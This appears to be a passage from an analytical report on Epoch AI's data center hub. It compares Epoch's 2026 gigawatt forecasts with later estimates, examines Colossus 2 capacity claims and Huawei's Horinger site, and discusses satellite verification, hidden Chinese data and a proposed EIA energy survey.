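When the hub launched, Epoch AI predicted that five sites would pass 1 GW of total facility power in 2026. The table compares that prediction with Epoch's later estimates for four of the sites. It omits the fifth, Colossus 2, whose disputed capacity needs separate discussion. The table converts IT power to facility power using Epoch's default multipliers of 1.2 for the three hyperscaler sites and 1.4 for Abilene.

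| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Facility power in that month | When it passed 1 GW | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 626 × 1.2 = 751 MW | March 2026, at 910 × 1.2 = 1,092 MW | Two months late |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 321 × 1.2 = 385 MW | Not yet; 636 × 1.2 = 763 MW in November 2026 | Missed |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 368 × 1.2 = 442 MW | Projected for July 2027, at 868 × 1.2 = 1,042 MW | Missed, by about 14 months on current plans |
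| Abilene (Oracle and OpenAI) | July 2026 | 412 × 1.4 = 577 MW | About November 2026, at 824 × 1.4 = 1,154 MW | About four months late |

None of the four forecasts came true on time, and using 1.4 for every site would not change that. New Carlisle came closest, missing by two months, which is well within the six-month error that Epoch allows for its dates. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* now lists 1,037 MW of IT power, or about 1.24 GW for the facility.

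Abilene's result depends on Epoch's estimated start date for the last two buildings, though only one of them is needed to pass the mark, since 7 × 103 × 1.4 is 1,009 MW. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that Epoch moved both buildings from July to November only in April 2026, after Oracle's post about 200 MW. Cleared sites and finished roofs had made the July date look reasonable.

Microsoft's Fayetteville site in Georgia, which Epoch now calls Fairwater Atlanta, was the most doubtful forecast from the start, and Epoch had labelled it "borderline 1 GW". Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists 636 MW of IT power. Epoch's best estimate of the facility's total power is about a quarter below 1 GW, though with its usual error factor of 1.4 the true figure could be slightly above 1 GW. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, and Epoch does not know whether Microsoft will be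 their tenant.

The shortfall at Prometheus is harder to interpret because Epoch changed what it counted. In April 2026 it removed five ordinary Meta data centers and a tent building from the site, after an industry expert advised that the data centers were not the ones Meta had converted for AI. Part of the shortfall therefore reflects a correction to the size of the project, and the rest looks like delay. Meta houses many of its chips at Prometheus in weatherproof tents, and by the end of August twelve tents in the northern part of the site looked complete but had no power. Two groups of six were waiting for gas-fired power plants.

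An infrared drone video from the same day gives unusually good evidence about the southern tents. Four of the six had warm roof vents, which closely matches the share of the neighbouring power plant's capacity that was running, about 69%. Electricity was the bottleneck here, as Pilz and colleagues had expected, but the difficulty was finishing local power plants rather than finding 9 GW in one place.

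All four errors are in the same direction, which suggests that the schedules were too optimistic. Shorter-term forecasts slipped as well. On 11 June 2026, Epoch expected New Carlisle to reach about 820,000 H100e ten days later; the hub now lists that step for 19 October. The date for Goodnight's first building moved from June to December. The first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was closer to its forecast, starting in April 2026 instead of March.

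These comparisons check Epoch's forecasts against Epoch's own later estimates, some of which are only projections whose dates have arrived. For example, in September Epoch projected that New Carlisle's latest expansion would start on 19 October, and the hub recorded that same date. True start dates could differ from the listed ones by weeks or months.

### Build times and projections to 2028

The launch post also gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction to the earliest date the site is expected to reach 1 GW. Without better information, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is not in place. Epoch AI (2025) summarised the result as build times that "can be 2 years or less".

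The range consisted of forecasts, because none of the tracked sites had reached 1 GW when Epoch published it. The lower end was xAI's own plan for Colossus 2. Abilene took about two years and five months, from land clearing in May 2024 to an estimated November 2026. For a campus that grows in stages, the build time depends heavily on which stage the count starts from. Prometheus would take more than five years on current plans, counting from April 2022, when land clearing began for its first buildings, but Meta began clearing land for the northern tents only around June 2025.

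In early November 2026, Epoch AI listed these as the largest planned sites:

| Site | Projected IT power | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

The plans can change quickly. In November 2025, before Microsoft's redesign, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027. Epoch's *Meta Hyperion* gives the Hyperion site 2,064 MW and 5.24 million H100e, with completion at the end of 2029.

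If Epoch AI has these sites right, the growth of the power record is about to slow. The three record-holders projected for 2028 have about half the power that the trend since 2024 predicts. A line fitted with a break between past and future sites gives growth of 1.5× a year after the break, or a doubling about every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence because it uses only five future points and some large projects may still be unknown. Such projects would make a slowdown less likely, while the history of slipping dates makes one more likely.

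Computing may slow less than power. In June 2026, Epoch expected the computing record to return to its trend around the start of 2028, even though the power record would not. This requires much more efficient chips. The projection for Hyperion implies about 2,500 H100e per megawatt, twice Abilene's figure, but Meta has yet to install the hardware.

Even with the expected slowdown, the industry would still be ahead of the 2025 paper's power trend. That trend, a doubling every 13 months starting from Colossus, reaches about 2.3 GW of facility power in May 2028, and Epoch expects Fairwater Wisconsin to have about 2.7 GW by then. Reaching 9 GW in June 2030 would then require the record for facility power to grow about 1.8× a year, faster than the 1.5× implied by the planned sites but slower than the 2.3× of the past two years.

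## Can outsiders use the data to check what companies and governments say?

Most of the 2026 forecasts were for buildings that nobody claimed were finished. But in January 2026 Elon Musk announced that a gigawatt was already running at Colossus 2, the fifth site on Epoch's list, and Epoch disagreed.

### Colossus 2

When the hub opened in November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026. Musk announced a working gigawatt cluster in January. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch replied that satellite images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. The cooling on site roughly limits how much power the chips can use. Epoch said it now expected the site to reach 1 GW by May.

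SpaceX's later S-1 filing, which Epoch AI quotes in its entry for the site, largely settled the dispute. It lists two clusters of 110,000 chips each, the first using 210 MW and the second 220 MW. At least 220,000 more chips and over 400 MW were to follow in the "next phase of expansion". Even if both clusters had been running in January, they would have totaled 430 MW, less than half of what Musk announced.

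The table gives Epoch's current timeline for the site. Facility power is IT power multiplied by the default of 1.4.

| Date | IT power | Facility power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 239 MW | 335 MW | 278,000 H100e |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | 686 MW | 556,000 H100e |
| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | 1,112,000 H100e |
| 27 November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |

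The best evidence for the method is that two estimates made before the filing almost matched its figures. In the SemiAnalysis article *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 chillers in August 2025 and estimated about 200 MW of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch's own count the next month gave the same capacity.

The later rows of the table are a weaker test, because Epoch built them partly from the filing. For June, it added up the server power of the filing's three phases (830 MW) and multiplied the total by 1.14 to get 946 MW. It used images to judge whether the third phase was finished. The cooling equipment looked sufficient for about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines for about 900 MW, so the physical evidence supports a figure 5–10% lower than the one Epoch lists.

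Epoch's forecasts for Colossus 2 have a mixed record. The site passed 1 GW of facility power between early April and mid-June, so the first forecast was two to four months too early and the revised forecast, for May, was about right. Epoch's August timeline then erred in the other direction. It showed no further increase in power until February 2027, when a third building would bring the site to 1,531 MW. In early November, Epoch still listed the site at 946 MW and ranked it second to New Carlisle. By the end of the month, Epoch had raised its figure by 300 MW, which made Colossus 2 the largest site in the hub by both power and computing capacity.

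On 29 November Musk claimed that a new 500-kilovolt connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power utility, would add almost 1 GW. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), the utility had given no figure or date, and its last documented approval was for somewhat over 100 MW. On 6 December Musk wrote that the site's IT power would double within about 30 days. 钛媒体's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, a Chinese news item, calculates that this would be roughly 2.5 GW.

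Epoch projected 1,776 MW in March 2027. To meet Musk's date, SpaceX would have to add in one month as much capacity as it had added in the 21 months since land clearing began. The new grid connection would not be enough by itself, since 1 GW of facility power supports only about 700 MW of IT power at a multiplier of 1.4. Cooling is another obstacle, since Epoch estimated in August that all the cooling then built, under construction or expected would total about 1,390 MW.

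Outside analysts Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) are more optimistic about SpaceX's speed. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, they report that 3.6 GW is already under construction and think the company could bring about 13 GW into operation across all its sites in 2027. Their forecast covers a whole year, though, while Musk's claim is about one site in one month. Images from January 2027 should show whether another gigawatt or so of cooling equipment is in place.

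### Huawei's Horinger site and the gap with China

Governments and commentators also make claims about which country is ahead, and here Epoch's evidence is much thinner. Its most detailed Chinese case is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put the campus at 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of IT power. The comparison with Colossus 2, using the June figures that were still current that day, is:

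Share of computing: 81,000 ÷ 1,112,000 ≈ 7%

Share of power: 170 ÷ 946 ≈ 18%

Horinger: 81,000 ÷ 170 ≈ 480 H100e per MW

Colossus 2: 1,112,000 ÷ 946 ≈ 1,180 H100e per MW

Colossus 2 had about 14 times the computing capacity, because it had 5.6 times the power and about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to American export controls. They describe China's energy supply as abundant, so a shortage of electricity is probably not why the site is smaller.

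Even if the 7% is off by a good deal, the campus is still much smaller than Colossus 2. If Epoch had misjudged the power of both sites by its usual factor of 1.4, in opposite directions, the true share would be about 4% or 14%. Epoch's figure also assumes that only 76% of the racks are in use. If all of them were, the campus would have about 107,000 H100e, or 10% of Colossus 2. The same assumption seems to explain why Cottier and Bye give the campus up to 286 MW for AI, while the hub projects 216 MW for late December, when a fourth AI building should open, since 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW.

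Epoch expects the campus to reach 141,000 H100e and 351 MW in early 2028. That would be about 8% of what Epoch projected in August for Colossus 2 in early 2027, so the gap between the two sites looks likely to last.

It may not represent a national gap. Cottier and Bye call Horinger a case study and one of the largest data centers in China, but the hub covers very few Chinese sites and could be missing a larger one. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* describes a possible example, first reported by Bloomberg in July 2026. Bloomberg said that Z.AI, a Chinese AI developer formerly called Zhipu, had finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. Bloomberg's source was one unnamed person. The five largest sites in Epoch's late-November summary are all American, although a full gigawatt of IT power would put Z.AI's site third.

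If the report is right and the site gets as much computing per megawatt as Horinger, it would have about 480,000 H100e once full, assuming the gigawatt refers to IT power. If the gigawatt refers to the whole facility, and the facility draws 1.4 times as much power as its IT equipment, the figure would be about 340,000. With this one site added, the largest Chinese site in the hub would have 31% to 43% of Colossus 2's June capacity instead of 7%.

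The site may be far from full. Epoch's projection for Horinger's next building implies about 1.8 kW per Huawei chip, and at that rate using 1 GW would take more than 500,000 chips. Bloomberg's source mentioned several Z.AI clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. A company can finish the buildings and electrical connections long before it has the chips to fill them.

Chip production is a better guide to the gap between the United States and China because it does not depend on finding every building. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply chip numbers by performance to estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing capacity than Nvidia. This comparison is incomplete because it covers only two companies, and Chinese firms also use American chips. For example, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site in Hebei province with Nvidia H20s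 equivalent to an estimated 32,000 H100s, running on 169 MW.

That is about 190 H100e per megawatt, well below Horinger's figure. But H100e understates how well a country with many H20s can serve users.

The site data and the production data both indicate that China has much less AI computing than the United States. Horinger by itself supports only the narrower claim that Huawei's flagship site is far smaller and less efficient than the largest American one.

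### Could satellite images verify an international agreement?

If governments agreed to limit or declare their AI data centers, each would want a way to check the others. A Federation of American Scientists study proposes satellite images as one part of a verification system. It points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a team that analyses satellite images to help verify nuclear safeguards. The study's author worked on the hub, so it is an informed account of the method but not an independent audit.

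The first of its two cases is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the previous day confirms this. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framework did not look nearly complete until August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company's schedule was certainly too optimistic. It had promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 its date for the first phase was December 2026.

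Early announcements of this kind are common. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 proposed campuses of over 100 MW. The institute, which advises data center operators, expects half of the campuses to be built and half of those to reach their planned capacity, so it concludes that companies will use about a quarter of the planned power. The share should be somewhat higher under those assumptions, because campuses that are built but fall short of their planned capacity will still use some power.

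The second case concerns a legal limit on gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12. This is the study's closest example to treaty verification, because outsiders could count equipment that stood outdoors and compare the total with a set limit. A foreign government would be unlikely to allow the flight that revealed the extra turbines, although the study argues that satellite images could also have revealed them.

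The study also used the images to estimate grid power at Colossus. A new substation was about the same size as a neighbouring one planned for 150 MW, so the author inferred that it would also supply 150 MW. This estimate matches the local utility's statements.

The study is frank about the limits:

- Images are poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations nobody has disclosed, especially smaller ones inside existing buildings.
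- They work better for construction than for operation. Once a site is finished, parked cars may be the only visible change.
- Clouds can hide a site, which is a serious obstacle in rainy regions.
- Ordinary satellite cameras cannot see chips, racks or indoor cooling equipment.

Thermal cameras could help with the second problem. The study mentions HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026 that can detect heat differences at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

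These limits affect some kinds of agreement more than others. The method would suit a treaty under which states declared their large sites and construction plans, since inspectors would know where to look. A cap on a country's total computing would be much harder to verify, because undeclared sites would matter most and are the hardest to find in images. Even at a declared site, small violations could go unnoticed. With Epoch's error factor of 1.4, an estimate from images often could not show whether a site limited to 100 MW was actually at 130 MW.

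Epoch AI's method could not check compliance with a rule about how a data center is used. When Anthropic rented the first Colossus site, Epoch AI recorded the same power and computing capacity before and after, and learned of the new user from Anthropic's announcement. An image also could not show whether Anthropic was training a new model there or answering customers' questions. Verifying compliance with a treaty that restricted large training runs would require other evidence, such as records from the chips or reports from inspectors inside the building.

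### Why Epoch hides some Chinese data

Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems in its GPU Clusters dataset and rounds their figures to one significant digit. It did this after reports that coverage by American think tanks had made Chinese organisations less open. Epoch wanted to protect its public sources and give owners less reason to remove information. Trusted researchers can ask for the full data.

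The rounding loses a lot of detail. A cluster of 14,900 chips becomes 10,000, while one of 15,100 becomes 20,000. Outsiders also cannot look up the original reports and redo the calculations without names, so they have to trust Epoch most for the country where its coverage is already poor.

The hub, by contrast, names both Huawei Horinger and Alibaba Zhangbei. This is less risky with satellite images, which an owner cannot delete. But Epoch still needs local documents to interpret the images. At Horinger, it took one building's completion date from a local government notice and the share of racks in use from a published figure for the district. If officials stopped publishing such details, Epoch could still count the cooling towers, but its estimate of the chips inside would be less certain.

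### What a mandatory survey would add

A government can ask data center owners directly. On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of data centers, called Form EIA-872. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would cover every American data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. The EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, each taking about nine hours to prepare. The survey would start in 2027 and collect data for the previous year. The public can comment on the proposal until 26 January 2027.

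According to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), the definition of a data center covers both separate buildings and clearly defined areas within buildings, along with their cooling and backup power. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would count too.

It is not yet certain that companies will have to answer. In April, the EIA told two senators that it planned a mandatory survey (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The senators had argued in an earlier letter, also published by Warren's office, that a 1974 law already allows the agency to demand such data from large energy users. The November notice does not state whether filing would be compulsory or list the questions, but the agency's voluntary pilot studies give some idea of the content. For those studies, the EIA identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around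 Washington, DC, and planned to ask about topics including energy sources, electricity consumption and servers (EIA, 2026).

The survey and the hub would complement each other:

| | Proposed EIA survey | Epoch's hub |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site | 1 MW | Roughly 100 MW once complete, with exceptions |
| Area | United States | Worldwide, but mostly the United States |
| Main measure | Energy used over a year | Peak power and computing capacity |
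| Source | Owners | Images, permits and company statements |
| Published detail | National totals | Individual named sites |
| Timing | Once a year, for the year before | Updated as new evidence arrives |

Owners know how much electricity they used, so their answers should be far more accurate than an estimate based on rooftop fans. The answers would also cover thousands of megawatts at sites too small for Epoch to track. But under a federal confidentiality law, the EIA would publish only aggregate results. Nobody outside the agency could use those to check a statement about one site, such as Musk's gigawatt claim in January 2026.

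Outsiders could still use the national totals to check Epoch's work as a whole. If Epoch's estimates for its American sites implied more electricity use than the EIA found at all American data centers combined, Epoch would have to be wrong somewhere. Outsiders would learn little from a lower figure, because the survey also covers data centers that do no AI work.

*Information is Power* (2026), by ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, calls for the government to make companies report the electricity used to train models separately from the electricity used to run them. Companies would have to supply this breakdown because it depends on what the chips are doing. ARI points out that published estimates of the energy used by one chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, partly because researchers have so little primary data.

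Other American rules could produce information about individual large sites, at least for officials. 商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal for utilities to report customers that use 50 MW or more to a register of large loads, including in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. The register would cover most sites of the size that Epoch tracks there, using data from utilities, which measure the electricity they deliver. It would not record chips. The chip counts for Colossus 2 came from a document that SpaceX had to file to sell shares.
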